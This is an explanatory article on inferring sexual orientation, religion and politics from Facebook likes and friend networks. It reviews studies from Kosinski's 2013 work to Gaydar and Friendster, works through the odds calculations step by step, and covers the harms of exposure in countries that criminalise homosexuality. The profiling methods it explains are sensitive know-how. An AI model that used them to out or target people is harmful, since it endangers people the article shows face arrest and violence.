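# Inferring Sexuality, Religion and Other Sensitive Traits from Social Network Data, and Why Hiding Individual Posts Does Not Prevent It

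## What is an inferred trait, and who can infer it?

Attribute inference means predicting a trait that a person has not disclosed, using other data about that person or data about other people. On a social network, the data come from ordinary activity such as liking pages, adding friends and leaving comments. Some predictions, such as a person's taste in music, are harmless. Others concern sensitive attributes, which are traits such as sexual orientation, religion, ethnicity, health or political opinion whose exposure can lead to harm or discrimination.

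Many studies have inferred personal traits from digital traces, but few have covered religion or sexual orientation. In *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, Hinds and Joinson (2018) reviewed 327 studies in which a computer predicted a demographic attribute from such traces. Gender appeared in 241 of them and age in 157, partly because a series of research workshops provided data sets for those two traits. Eight studies dealt with religion and seven with sexual orientation.

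### Recorded data and predicted information

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, distinguished the data a service records from the information someone can statistically predict from it. As an example, they described a large American retailer that used its records of customers' purchases to predict which female customers were pregnant, then sent them well-timed offers. Some women may welcome vouchers for prenatal vitamins, but for an unmarried woman whose family would not accept a pregnancy, the vouchers could be disastrous, even if she was not pregnant. She had told the retailer nothing about a pregnancy, so she had no statement to withdraw.

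Inferring a trait is different from identifying an anonymous person, although the two often appear together. In *Privacy in Social Media*, a survey of the research, Beigi and Liu (2018) use the term attribute disclosure for learning something new about a person, and identity disclosure for matching a record in a released data set to a known individual. Researchers did this matching with film ratings that Netflix had published without names, by linking them to profiles on the film site IMDb. Attribute disclosure can also happen when the person's identity is already known, as when a stranger guesses the religion of a woman who posts under her own name.

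### How a model learns the trait

Predicting a trait that someone has not disclosed depends on information from people who have disclosed theirs. Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, describe this as an attack that spreads attribute information from users who show it publicly to users who have left it out.

The modeller starts with labelled examples, which are people whose records and trait are both known. Kosinski and colleagues took their labels from Facebook profiles. They counted a man as homosexual if his "Interested in" field listed only men, and as heterosexual if it listed women. For religion, they used 18,833 people whose profiles listed them as Christian or Muslim.

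A program then works through the examples and learns which items go with the trait. In the simplest kind of model every item gets a weight: positive if it makes the trait more likely, negative if it makes the trait less likely, close to zero if it tells the model nothing. For a new person the model adds up the weights of whatever is in the record:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the person has the item and 0 if not, each w is that item's learned weight, and b is a starting value that reflects how common the trait is among the examples. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. A few dozen items can add up to a high score even if each one reveals little.

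The modeller first tests the model on people who disclosed the trait but whose answers were not used to train it, then applies it to people who did not disclose the trait.

This method has three weaknesses that better software does not remove. The labels come from what people say about themselves, so a closeted man who wrote that he was interested in women enters the training data as heterosexual. The model is tested only on people who disclosed the trait. People who conceal it may also differ in what they like, whom they befriend and how they write, and nobody has their true answers to check the predictions against. Finally, a model can only choose among the labels in its training data, so one trained only on Christians and Muslims will classify an atheist as one or the other.

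### Behaviour, friends and text

The records come in three main kinds. One is behaviour, such as likes, purchases and app reviews. A record of this kind is usually a proxy, meaning that it is statistically associated with the trait but does not state it. Gong and Liu mention apps that are popular only in certain cities, so using one is a proxy for having lived there. *From Beats to Breaches* (2026), a study of what people's playlists reveal about them, places music in the same class, alongside emoji use and video game data, which earlier work had linked to private traits.

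The friendship graph records who is connected to whom. It is informative because people tend to be connected to others like themselves, a tendency called homophily. In Gong and Liu's example, if more than half of a student's friends study computer science at one university, the student quite probably does too. This kind of evidence is awkward because it consists largely of what other people chose to reveal. Hinds and Joinson note that a person's private attributes may be identifiable from other people's data, and ask what informed consent could mean in that case.

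Text is the third source. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes the current form of the task, which is to predict attributes from a user's history of short posts and comments and return the posts that support each prediction. Its tests cover eight attributes, including age, income, occupation and place of birth, but not religion or sexual orientation, so its results are only indirect evidence about those two.

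An observer can combine data on a user's friends with data on their behaviour. Gong and Liu built an attack that does this, and found that it correctly identified attributes for more users than attacks that used only one of the two.

### What counts as a good prediction

Claims about accuracy in this field use several measures that are easy to confuse. In the sample that Kosinski and colleagues used, 4.3% of the men, or about 43 in every 1,000, counted as homosexual. The share of a population that has a trait is called the trait's base rate.

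Suppose that a model flags 100 of those 1,000 men as gay and that 30 of the 100 are (the numbers are invented). Precision is the share of flagged people who have the trait, here 30%. Recall is the share of people with the trait whom the model flags, here 30 of the 43 gay men, or about 70%. So the model finds most of the gay men, but most of the men it flags are not gay.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen gay man a higher score than a randomly chosen straight man. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect model yields 1. The best-known figure from the 2013 study, 88% for telling gay men from straight men, is an AUC. It measures how well the model ranks such pairs, not the chance that it is right about one particular man.

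### Who might be looking

How much an inference matters depends a good deal on who makes it. A stranger sees only what is public, but can collect it in bulk with a program. Even if a user hides their friend list, a stranger can still see a connection if the friend's own list is public. A friend also sees what the user shares only with friends, and Kosinski and colleagues name Facebook friends, along with companies and governments, among those who could run prediction software.

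Third-party apps are programs by outside developers that users allow to access their accounts. The 2013 study got its data through one such app, myPersonality, which 58,466 American volunteers used to share their Facebook likes and profile information.

A data broker collects personal information from many sources and sells it, generally without dealing with the people concerned. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, issued a complaint against one, *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*. According to the complaint, Mobilewalla helped clients target "Hispanic churchgoers" and members of the LGBTQ+ community. The company worked mainly from phone locations, not social networks, but the reasoning was the same. To estimate the race of people at the 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd, it looked at where they had worshipped. An employee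 explained by email that "African-American churches indicate you are likely black". The company settled, and the FTC banned it from selling sensitive location data.

Governments have powers that brokers lack, such as seizing devices. Human Rights Watch, in *Senegal* (2026), reports that Senegalese security officials said they had arrested people on suspicion of same-sex conduct using third-party allegations, raids on private premises, and information from phones they had seized earlier.

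The platform can also infer traits, because it keeps posts, connections and many clicks, whatever users hide from one another. *Examining the Data Practices of Social Media and Video Streaming Services* (2024), an FTC staff report, reported that large services fed personal information about users and non-users into their algorithms, data analytics and AI. Both groups had little ability to opt out. The findings cover practices in 2019 and 2020, so they are a poor guide to what any one company does today.

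### Two ways of hiding

Someone who wants to keep a trait private will usually start with the items that seem to give it away. Content sanitisation means removing, hiding or rewriting individual items of that sort, as when a gay man withdraws his like from a gay-rights page. (Beigi and Liu use "sanitizing" for what a company does to a data set before publishing it. The idea is similar, but there the company decides what goes.)

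An audience-based privacy control is a setting that lets a user choose whether an item is visible to the public, to friends or to a chosen list. A woman might show photographs of a church picnic only to her friends. Unlike deletion, this leaves the photographs on the platform's servers.

Both methods work on one item at a time, but a prediction draws on a person's whole record and sometimes on other people's records. Kosinski and colleagues warned that "merely avoiding explicitly homosexual content may be insufficient" to keep others from discovering someone's sexual orientation.

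### Why sexuality and religion are the test cases

One practical reason is that both traits can stay invisible and many people leave them unstated, yet enough others filled in the relevant profile fields to supply labelled examples. The two traits also differ usefully in their base rates. Gay men were a small minority of the men in the 2013 sample, while 90% of the people in its religion data were Christian, so a model that always answered "Christian" would have been right nine times in ten.

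The more important reason is the harm that exposure can cause. In June 2026, ILGA World, a federation of LGBTI organisations, counted 65 UN member states that criminalise consensual same-sex acts. The total had risen in 2025 for the first time in almost a decade. *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time*, an article from the Irish outlet GCN, reports that seven of these states prescribe the death penalty and that its legal status is uncertain in five more. ILGA World drew its map in May, before a new penal code took effect on 11 June in Niger, where homosexuality had been legal. The code sets prison terms of five to ten years, as the Associated Press reported in *Niger military junta introduces new penal code criminalizing homosexuality* (2026).

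Senegal doubled its maximum sentence to ten years in March 2026. A Senegalese rights group counted at least 212 arrests between February and July, a total that Human Rights Watch could not independently verify. In August a judge dismissed the charges against 28 of 99 men in one case, after they had been through detention and a media uproar. Many have gone back to their normal lives, but an Erasing 76 Crimes article is titled *People accused of homosexuality—who are later released—are being destroyed by the media* (2026).

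An accusation can do this damage with almost no evidence. In February 2008 a Senegalese gossip magazine printed two dozen photographs from a party and claimed they showed homosexuals at a "gay marriage". Neither the photographs nor any other evidence showed homosexual conduct, according to Human Rights Watch's *Senegal law promotes violence against homosexuals* (2010). The police still arrested some of the men pictured, but soon released them. Threats and attacks followed for months and drove many gay people into hiding or exile.

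Revealing a person's religion can be as risky as revealing their sexuality wherever a community or state punishes people for their faith or for leaving it. The two traits can also combine to put someone at risk. According to the Mobilewalla complaint, an unnamed group used location data from mobile devices to identify a Catholic priest who had visited places associated with LGBTQ+ people. The exposure forced him to resign.

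None of the Senegalese cases is known to have involved a predictive model. Police there relied on phones, informers and raids, which take effort for each suspect. A model takes very little effort per person, and Kosinski and colleagues saw this as the danger, because anyone with the data could apply one to large numbers of people without their consent or knowledge. They added that such predictions, "even if incorrect", could threaten a person's well-being, freedom or life.

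## How do likes reveal religion and sexuality?

A Facebook like is a click that records approval of something, such as a band, shop, slogan or television series. Most likes seem too trivial to hide. In 2013, when Facebook still made likes public by default, Kosinski and colleagues showed that a person's likes were enough to predict sexual orientation, religion and more than a dozen other traits.

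The 58,466 Americans who shared their records through the myPersonality app had liked 55,814 different things between them. Their average age was about 26, and 62% were women. They averaged 170 likes each, but heavy users raise the average, and half of the volunteers had 68 or fewer. Based on the "Interested in" field, 4.3% of the men and 2.4% of the women counted as homosexual.

### From a list of likes to a probability

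The researchers began with a table that had one row for each volunteer and one column for each like. A cell contained 1 if the volunteer had that like and 0 if not. Only about ten million of the more than three billion cells, or three in every thousand, contained a 1.

A model could learn a separate weight for each of the 55,814 columns, but with few gay men to learn from, it would pick up coincidences. If three gay men and no straight men liked the same bakery, the bakery would look like strong evidence, and the next man to like it would get a misleading score. Statisticians call this overfitting. Omelianenko (2017), in *Applying Deep Machine Learning for psycho-demographic profiling of Internet users*, gives it as one reason to shrink the table before training. Another is that many columns contain much the same information, so merging them loses little.

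Kosinski and colleagues shrank the table with singular-value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique that replaces the columns with a much smaller set of components. Each component is a pattern of likes that tend to turn up together. Every like has a number in that pattern, called a loading, which is far from zero if the like is a strong part of it. A volunteer's score on a component is the sum of the loadings of everything they liked:

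c = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

Each x is 1 or 0, as in the table, and each v is a loading. SVD orders the components by how much of the original table each reproduces, starting with the most, which makes it easy to keep only the top ones. The researchers kept 100 for most traits but 30 for sexual orientation, because fewer people had stated their orientation.

A related technique produces groups of likes that are easier to interpret than components. *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (Goethals, Matz and colleagues, 2023) applied it to likes from the same app. One of its 50 groups centred on Sarah Palin, Fox News and Mitt Romney. Another combined The Bible and Jesus Daily with Christian bands such as Third Day and Switchfoot. Likes in either group were good evidence that someone was a Republican, so liking Christian bands also helped predict a person's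 politics.

The last step was logistic regression, which is the weighted sum described earlier with component scores in place of individual likes:

score = b + β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + … + β₃₀c₃₀

The regression for sexual orientation therefore had only 31 numbers to estimate. But each c is a sum over likes, so multiplying everything out gives a weight for each of the 55,814 likes. A page that no openly gay man in the sample had liked could therefore still raise a man's score, if it tended to appear alongside pages that gay men did like. The components also came from all 58,466 volunteers, so even people who left "Interested in" blank helped to establish which likes go together.

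The researchers tested the model with ten-fold cross-validation. They split the labelled volunteers into ten groups, trained the regression on nine, predicted the trait for the tenth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group once.

### How well the model ranked people

The model distinguished gay from straight men with an AUC of 0.88, and lesbian from straight women with an AUC of 0.75. Its AUC was 0.82 for distinguishing Christians from Muslims and 0.85 for Democrats from Republicans. For comparison, it was 0.93 for distinguishing men from women, and only 0.60 for predicting whether a person's parents had separated before they turned 21.

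Kosinski and colleagues also tested how many likes a prediction needs. They took 500 users with at least 300 likes each and ran the models on random selections of between 1 and 300 likes per user. Predictions from even one random like were noticeably better than guessing. More likes improved the predictions, but by less and less. The paper reports these results only for gender, age and Openness, a personality trait that covers curiosity and imagination. Religion and sexual orientation probably follow a similar pattern, since the method is the same, but the number of likes needed could be quite different.

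### Popular pages did most of the work

Some likes were obviously related to the trait they predicted. Science News reported that liking Jesus Christ was strong evidence of being Christian, and liking the No H8 Campaign, which supports same-sex marriage, was a good predictor that a man was gay. Other links were less obvious. Liking MAC Cosmetics or the musical *Wicked* also suggested that a man was gay, while liking the Wu-Tang Clan or a page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" suggested that he was straight. Hinds and Joinson list more examples from the same study, including Adidas Originals and Yahoo as signs that a woman was straight.

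But fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, such as "Being Gay" or "Gay Marriage", so the model had to rely mostly on more popular but less informative likes. Kosinski and colleagues give Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives* as examples, both only moderately indicative of being gay.

The explicit pages can explain only a small part of the model's accuracy. If 5% of the gay men had liked one, and the model had ranked all of these men above every straight man but ranked the other 95% at random, its AUC would have been 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.53. To reach 0.88 overall, it must have scored at least 0.87 on the gay men who had liked no such page.

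These men seldom liked gay pages, even though they openly stated on their profiles that they were interested in men. A man who conceals his orientation probably likes such pages even less often, and so has few of those likes to delete.

The paper gives no comparable figure for religion. American Christians may well like openly religious pages more often than gay men like openly gay ones, since they usually risk less by doing so, so the 5% figure may not apply to them.

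Rare likes generally seem to matter little for prediction. Using a later release of the same data, Omelianenko dropped every like shared by fewer than 150 users and every user with fewer than 50 likes, which removed more than 99% of the distinct likes. Keeping rarer likes and less active users made predictions of traits such as gender and personality worse, although the less active users may account for some of that.

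Facebook had the same problem when it tried to protect sensitive traits. In 2022 it stopped letting advertisers target people by interests such as "Gay Pride" and "Islamic Calendar". But as Goethals and colleagues point out, an algorithm that chooses who sees an ad can still learn from the other things that gay users tend to like. They also cite journalists at The Markup, a non-profit news organisation, who found that "Hispanic Culture" was no longer on the list of interests but "Spanish Language" still was.

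### How five weak clues add up

Suppose that 4.3% of men are gay, as in the 2013 sample, and that 20% of gay men and 10% of straight men like a certain page. Out of 1,000 men, about 9 of the 43 gay men and 96 of the 957 straight men would like the page. A man who likes it therefore has only about an 8% chance of being gay.

Now take five such pages, each twice as common among gay men, and suppose that the likes are independent. This means that within each group, liking one page makes a man neither more nor less likely to like the others. The easiest way to combine the five is to use odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. The starting odds are 0.043 / 0.957, or about 0.045. Each like doubles them:

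0.045 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 ≈ 1.44

Odds of 1.44 correspond to a probability of 1.44 / 2.44, or about 59%. With each like, the probability rises, from 4% to 8%, 15%, 26%, 42% and then 59%. None of the five pages has anything to do with being gay, so a man checking his likes for something revealing would have no reason to pick out any of them.

Likes can also lower the probability. If the same man likes two pages that are half as common among gay men as among straight men, each like halves the odds, and the probability that he is gay falls back to 26%. The same evidence produces a higher probability when the trait is more common. One in ten people in the study's religion data was Muslim, so five independent likes, each twice as common among Muslims as among Christians, would raise the probability that someone is Muslim from 10% to 78%.

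Real likes are correlated, so the true rise in probability is smaller. A man who likes *Wicked* is more likely to like other musicals, whatever his orientation, so a second musical adds less evidence than the first. If all five likes reflected only a single hobby, they would count as one clue and the probability would stay at 8%. A realistic set of five would probably put it between 8% and 59%.

Models differ in how they handle this overlap. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, rebuilt the 2013 method on 164,883 American users of the same app and compared it with a simpler model called naive Bayes. Naive Bayes treats likes as independent, as the calculation above does, so it tends to "double count" likes that go together. Logistic regression sets all its weights jointly, so it can divide the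 weight among overlapping likes. Naive Bayes predicted only slightly less well, so even a model that mishandles the overlap can be useful to someone who wants to profile people.

### What later studies confirmed

Goethals and colleagues did the most recent re-analysis of the sexual-orientation results because they needed working models to test what happens when users hide likes. They had data on 220,489 volunteers. Among those with a stated orientation, about 1,050 of 22,477 men were gay and about 780 of 29,309 women were lesbian. Instead of using SVD to limit overfitting, the team trained logistic regression directly on the likes and penalized large weights. They excluded anyone with fewer than ten likes.

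| Groups to tell apart | AUC in 2013 | AUC in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gay and straight men | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Lesbian and straight women | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Men and women | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Christians and Muslims | 0.82 | not tested |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 | not tested |
| Democrats and all others with a stated view | not tested | 0.77 |
| Republicans and all others with a stated view | not tested | 0.82 |

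The results for sexual orientation barely changed, so they do not depend on SVD. The gap between men and women also remained. Kosinski and colleagues had suggested that gay and straight men differ more in their online behaviour than lesbian and straight women do, and the 2023 figures are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it. The political figures look lower, but the task was harder, because in 2013 the model only had to tell Democrats from Republicans, whereas in 2023 it had to identify one party's supporters in a group where most people belonged to neither party. Like the 2013 political result, the 0.82 for religion comes from the easier task of telling two groups apart, in this case members of two faiths.

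All of these likes came from one app, myPersonality, so the results do not independently confirm one another. The app collected its data between 2007 and 2012. The database went offline in 2018 and its creators no longer share it, according to *A prediction-focused approach to personality modeling*. The 2023 figures therefore describe what people liked more than a decade earlier. The specific pages are surely out of date, but someone with new labels could train the same kind of model on newer pages.

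Outside researchers have difficulty getting enough fresh labels. Marengo and Settanni recruited 601 Facebook users for a study of personality and examined likes going back up to ten years. Only about 158 of the users were men. If 4.3% of those men were gay, as in the 2013 sample, a model of sexual orientation would have had about seven gay men to learn from.

### Other kinds of record

In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the 2013 study, Kosinski said similar predictions could be made from "all manner of digital data". The paper's reasoning was that a list of liked musicians contains much the same information as a list of songs someone has played. Later researchers have tested the idea on several kinds of data, though mostly to predict politics, personality or income.

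In *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints*, Kitchner, Anantharama and colleagues (2021) studied about 91,000 users of the discussion site Reddit. Their best models predicted users' economic ideology with 90.63% accuracy and their social ideology with 82.02% accuracy from activity in non-political forums alone. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used the likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans to predict their income. The predictions correlated with actual income at up to 0.43.

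One direct clue can be as informative as many indirect ones. Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2017), in *Parsimonious data*, matched survey answers to public Facebook activity and found that a single like on a politician's post could reveal as much about how someone meant to vote as hundreds of mixed likes. Liking "Being Gay" is a similarly direct clue to a man's sexuality, but few gay men in the 2013 study had liked it.

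Web browsing has been less revealing, at least in Germany. In *Predicting political attitudes from web tracking data*, Kirkizh, Ulloa and colleagues (2024) compared more than 19 million website visits by 1,003 people with their survey answers on immigration, populism, trust and other subjects. The visits predicted those attitudes only to a limited extent. One possible reason is that a visit is a weaker signal than a like, since people visit plenty of sites they do not care for.

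Another possible reason is that ordinary people are harder to classify than people who announce their views. Hinds and Joinson describe a test in which Cohen and Ruths tried to predict the political orientation of three groups of Twitter users. Accuracy was 91% for American politicians, 84% for users who stated their orientation in their accounts, and 68% for users who often mentioned politics but never declared a side. The AUC of 0.88 for sexual orientation comes entirely from men who filled in the "Interested in" field, so if the same pattern holds, it is too optimistic for men who left the field blank.

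The evidence on music listening comes from a much smaller group. *From Beats to Breaches* used more than 10,000 public playlists from 739 people to predict traits such as age, country, smoking and personality. Its neural networks beat simpler methods on 9 of 15 traits. The study lists sexual orientation as something an attacker might want to infer, but its data did not include it.

Even the ads people see, which they don't choose, reveal something about them. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) reports that Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash could guess a person's party preference from the ads in one short browsing session 35.13% of the time, modestly better than the 20% expected by chance. Accuracy was still 34.63% when the researchers removed information about the order of the ads, so nearly all of the evidence was in the overall mix.

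## What do friends reveal about people who say nothing?

A user who likes no pages and leaves every profile field blank still has friends, many of whom have filled in their own profiles. Because people tend to befriend others like themselves, a pattern called homophily, those profiles are evidence about the user. The strength of the evidence depends on the trait, since some traits shape friendships far more than others.

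### From a friend list to a probability

Suppose that 7% of a gay man's friends are openly gay men, compared with 1% of a straight man's. These percentages are invented, but their ratio is close to one that FlowingData, a statistics blog, reported from a study of Facebook users at one American university. Gay men in that study had about seven times as many gay friends as straight men did.

The starting odds are 0.045, as in the earlier example with likes. Each openly gay friend multiplies the odds by 7. Every other friend multiplies them by 0.93 / 0.99, which lowers them slightly. For a man with 50 friends, g of whom are openly gay, the odds become:

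0.045 × 7^g × (0.93 / 0.99)^(50 − g)

If one of the man's 50 friends is openly gay, the probability that he is gay is about 1%. This is below the initial 4.3% because the other 49 friends lower the estimate. The probability is 10% with two openly gay friends, 45% with three and 86% with four.

Friends provide overlapping evidence, just as likes do, especially if they all sing in the same choir, so 86% would be too high for most real friend lists.

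A model can also use friends of friends, which helps most when the friends have left the field blank. If a woman's friends do not state a religion but most of their other friends are Muslim, her friends are probably Muslim, and she probably is too, though this is less certain. The evidence weakens at each step, but there is more of it, since most people have many more friends of friends than friends.

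### The Gaydar study

In 2007, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree tried to infer sexual orientation from people's friends in a term project called Gaydar, for a class on law and ethics at MIT. Their paper appeared in the online journal *First Monday* (Volume 14, Number 10, 2009). Few researchers have done similar work since; Hinds and Joinson found only two studies that predicted sexual orientation from network data.

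The two students analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles of MIT students and alumni, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Too much information’*. They used the gender, "Interested in" field and friend list from each profile. They based their predictions on the percentage of a user's friends who identified themselves as gay men, and used logistic regression to turn that percentage into a probability.

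Johnson (2009) reports in the Boston Globe article *Project ‘Gaydar’* that Jernigan and Mistree trained their model on 1,544 men who said they were straight, 33 who said they were gay and 21 who said they were bisexual. They then applied it to 947 men who had not stated an orientation. They happened to know that ten of these men were gay, and the model predicted all ten correctly.

This is weak evidence. A program that finds only 74% of gay men would still get ten out of ten about one time in twenty, so this one could be missing a quarter of them. The check also didn't measure how many straight men the program wrongly flagged. If 2% of the 947 were gay, as among the men who stated an orientation, that is about 20 men. A program that found all of them but also flagged 5% of the others would have flagged about 46 straight men.

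The ten men were not a random sample either. Two fellow students already knew they were gay, and a man whose fellow students know he is gay may well have more openly gay friends than a man who has told nobody.

The technique worked less well for lesbians and for bisexual men and women. This may be partly because its predictor counts friends who are gay men, and lesbians don't necessarily have many. For bisexual men, there were also only 21 examples to learn from.

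### When friends are poor evidence

Gaydar could work because gay men at MIT had more gay friends than straight men did. Zheleva and Getoor (2009) found in *To Join or Not to Join* that other traits hardly showed up in friendships. They took data from several sites, including the photo-sharing site Flickr and the Facebook profiles of first-year students at a small college, hid a trait for half of the users, and tried different ways to recover it.

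| Method | Country (Flickr) | Gender (Facebook) | Political views (Facebook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | 27.7% | 50.0% | 56.5% |
| Give the most common answer among the user's friends | 28.4% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Learn a weight for each possible friend | 56.5% | 68.6% | 58.1% |
| Learn a weight for each group | 63.5% | 73.4% | 45.2% |

Each figure is the share of hidden users for whom the method was right. Counting friends' traits, which is essentially what Gaydar did, was only slightly more accurate than the simplest possible guess.

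Friends revealed little about political views because students were barely more likely to befriend people who shared theirs. About 40% of friendships at the college were between students with the same political label. Given how many students held each view, about 38% would have matched if students had ignored politics when choosing friends. First-year students may simply befriend whoever lives on their corridor.

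Half of the friendships were between students of the same gender, as expected by chance, so counting a student's male and female friends did not help predict gender. But the third method, which treats each possible friend as the earlier models treated a like, reached 68.6%. Presumably some students had mostly female friends and others mostly male friends, so being friends with one of them was a clue regardless of that student's own gender. A friend list can therefore reveal a trait even when friends are no more likely than chance to share it.

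Groups revealed more than friends did on Flickr, and the most informative groups were those whose members had the trait in common. Zheleva and Getoor measured this with entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of a group's public members from a particular country. A group whose members all come from one country has an entropy of 0. If 90% come from one country and 10% from another, the entropy is about 0.47. When the researchers kept only groups with an entropy below 0.5 and enough public profiles, they could predict the country of about half the hidden users, with 83.6% accuracy.

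One informative group was called "::PONX::", which turned out to be the title of a Mexican magazine. A member claimed to be from all over the world but was most likely from Mexico. Making a profile private did not prevent this inference, because at the time neither Flickr nor Facebook let users hide their membership of public groups.

Zheleva and Getoor treated favourite books, films and music as the "groups" on Facebook because the data contained no others. These groups predicted political views less accurately than the simplest guess. The study did not test sexuality or religion.

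Friends may reveal more about a person's politics when the network extends beyond a single college. Johnson describes a study by Murat Kantarcioglu and a student at the University of Texas at Dallas that used 167,000 profiles and 3 million links from the Dallas–Fort Worth area. Friendship links alone predicted political affiliation better than guessing, though adding details from people's own profiles improved accuracy.

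### Adding what the user does

Gong and Liu measured how much using friends and behaviour together improves inferences about people's college major, employer and cities lived in. Their data covered 1.1 million users of Google+, a social network that Google launched in 2011. It included 5.3 million friendships and the apps, books and films that the users had reviewed on Google Play.

The method predicts a person's trait by passing votes through the network. That person starts with all the votes and passes them to friends, to people who reviewed the same items, and to people who list the same attributes. Those people pass votes on in the same way, so some reach friends of friends. In each of 20 rounds, a tenth of everyone's votes goes back to the person at the start, which keeps the votes from spreading too far. Without that step, the method would give the same answer for everybody. At the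 end, each user divides their votes among the majors, employers and cities on their own profile, and the answers with the most votes become the prediction.

Gong and Liu's reported gains imply that the method's first guess was right for about 43% of the test users, averaged over the three traits. The best method using only friends was right for about 36%, and the best using only reviews for about 21%. Guessing the most common answers would have been right for 7%. Friends were the better source here, but only a third of the users had reviewed anything, so likes might have done better than reviews.

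A logistic regression in which Gong and Liu simply combined friends and reviews as inputs did worse than the best method using friends alone.

The most worrying result is the method's accuracy on people who are easy to predict. It guessed the correct city for 57% of all users, but was right more than 90% of the time when it answered only for the half about whom it was most confident. An observer who wants to find some people with a trait, but not all, can ignore the difficult cases.

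### What happens when other people disclose more

The largest test of whether friends reveal sexual orientation used data from Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) analyzed 3,431,335 public profiles, mostly from the United States, with about 11 million friendships between them. The profiles came from a copy the Internet Archive made before the site shut down.

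Friendster let users state whether they wanted to date or have a relationship with men, women or both. The researchers combined this with their gender to sort 1,027,400 users into six classes. These labels are rough. A quarter of the users counted as bisexual and only about 6% as gay or lesbian, so some may have ticked both boxes for reasons that had little to do with their orientation.

For each user, the researchers looked at the people one, two and three steps away in the friendship graph. At each distance they recorded the number of people, their average age, and how many had each gender, relationship status, romantic interest and orientation. They also counted direct friends a second time, giving more weight to those who shared many other friends with the user.

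These numbers were the inputs to a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a user has more than two gay friends, and assigns the user to a class. The forest predicts the class that most trees assign.

The researchers mainly varied the disclosure rate R, the probability that a user has told the network their orientation. When R was 0.3, for example, they picked about 30% of the users at random, trained the forest on them and predicted the orientation of the rest. Users whose orientation was hidden no longer counted as gay or straight in their friends' records, but all the friendship links remained. The researchers repeated this ten times for each value of R.

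To compare classes of very different sizes, they used Cohen's kappa, which measures how much better a prediction is than chance:

κ = (Pr(a) − Pr(e)) / (1 − Pr(e))

Pr(a) is the share of predictions that match the true label. Pr(e) is the share that would match by chance, given how often each label occurs among the predictions and the true labels. Cohen's kappa ranges from 0 for chance-level prediction to 1 for perfect prediction.

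In a group of 1,000 people that includes 40 gay men, a model that flags nobody classifies 960 people correctly. Its κ is 0 because chance would give the same accuracy. A second model flags 40 people, 20 of whom are gay men. It also classifies 960 people correctly, but flagging 40 people at random would classify only about 923 correctly, so its κ is (0.960 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. Both models have the same accuracy, but only the second identifies gay men better than chance.

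Sarigol and colleagues then fitted a straight line to κ as a function of R and called its slope the privacy leak factor. It was 0.24 for gay men and 0.02 for straight men. As R rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the fitted κ rises by about 0.19 for gay men and by less than 0.02 for straight men.

A gay man who never disclosed his orientation still became easier to identify as other people disclosed theirs on their own profiles. Once about 30% of users had done so, which users they were made little difference to the overall accuracy of the predictions. One friend's silence would therefore not usually protect him, though it might if he had only a few friends.

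A leak factor measures how fast predictions improve, not how good they are. The factor for lesbians was also 0.02, but in their case because the model rarely found them at any disclosure rate. Precision for lesbians reached 60%, while recall stayed between 2% and 4%. At best, then, the model would expose about 40 of every 1,000 lesbians and wrongly flag about 27 other people.

Press reports omitted this distinction. Gizmodo, a technology site, reported that the algorithms could predict sexual orientation with 60% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing, but labeling everyone a straight man would have been right 47% of the time.

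The experiment probably overstates the problem somewhat, because it hid people's orientations at random. Gay users have more reason than straight users to leave the field blank, so in practice a model would have fewer openly gay friends to count.

### People with no account

Sarigol and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shadow profile. A partial profile contains information that a network infers about a member who withheld it, as in the experiment above. A full profile describes someone who has no account.

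A social network's operator can learn that a non-member exists when members upload their phone or email contacts. If five members have the same unregistered email address in their contacts, those five people probably know its owner. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2012) showed that the operator could also predict which non-members know each other. Under certain conditions, such predictions were right about 40% of the time, according to *What online social networks may know about non-members* (2012).

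Friendster numbered its accounts in the order people joined, so Sarigol and colleagues could test full shadow profiles by treating the first 60% of users, for example, as members and everyone who joined later as outsiders. They assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of the members had uploaded their contacts. They then used the forest to predict an outsider's class, including their gender, from the people one and two steps away.

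Predictions about outsiders improved as the network grew. Here the leak factor is the slope of κ against the share of eventual users who have joined. Its average over the six classes was between 0.12 and 0.16, depending on how many members had uploaded their contacts. The table compares the two experiments, using the 90% figure for the second.

| Group | Share of users | Leak factor as more users disclose | Leak factor for outsiders as the network grows |
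|---|---|---|---|
| Straight men | 47% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Straight women | 23% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Bisexual women | 16% | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Bisexual men | 9% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Gay men | 4% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Lesbians | 2% | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The ranking is almost completely different for outsiders. Gay men were by far the most exposed group when other members disclosed more, but among outsiders their factor was the second lowest, above only that of lesbians. So the Friendster data do not support a general rule that minorities lose the most privacy through their friends.

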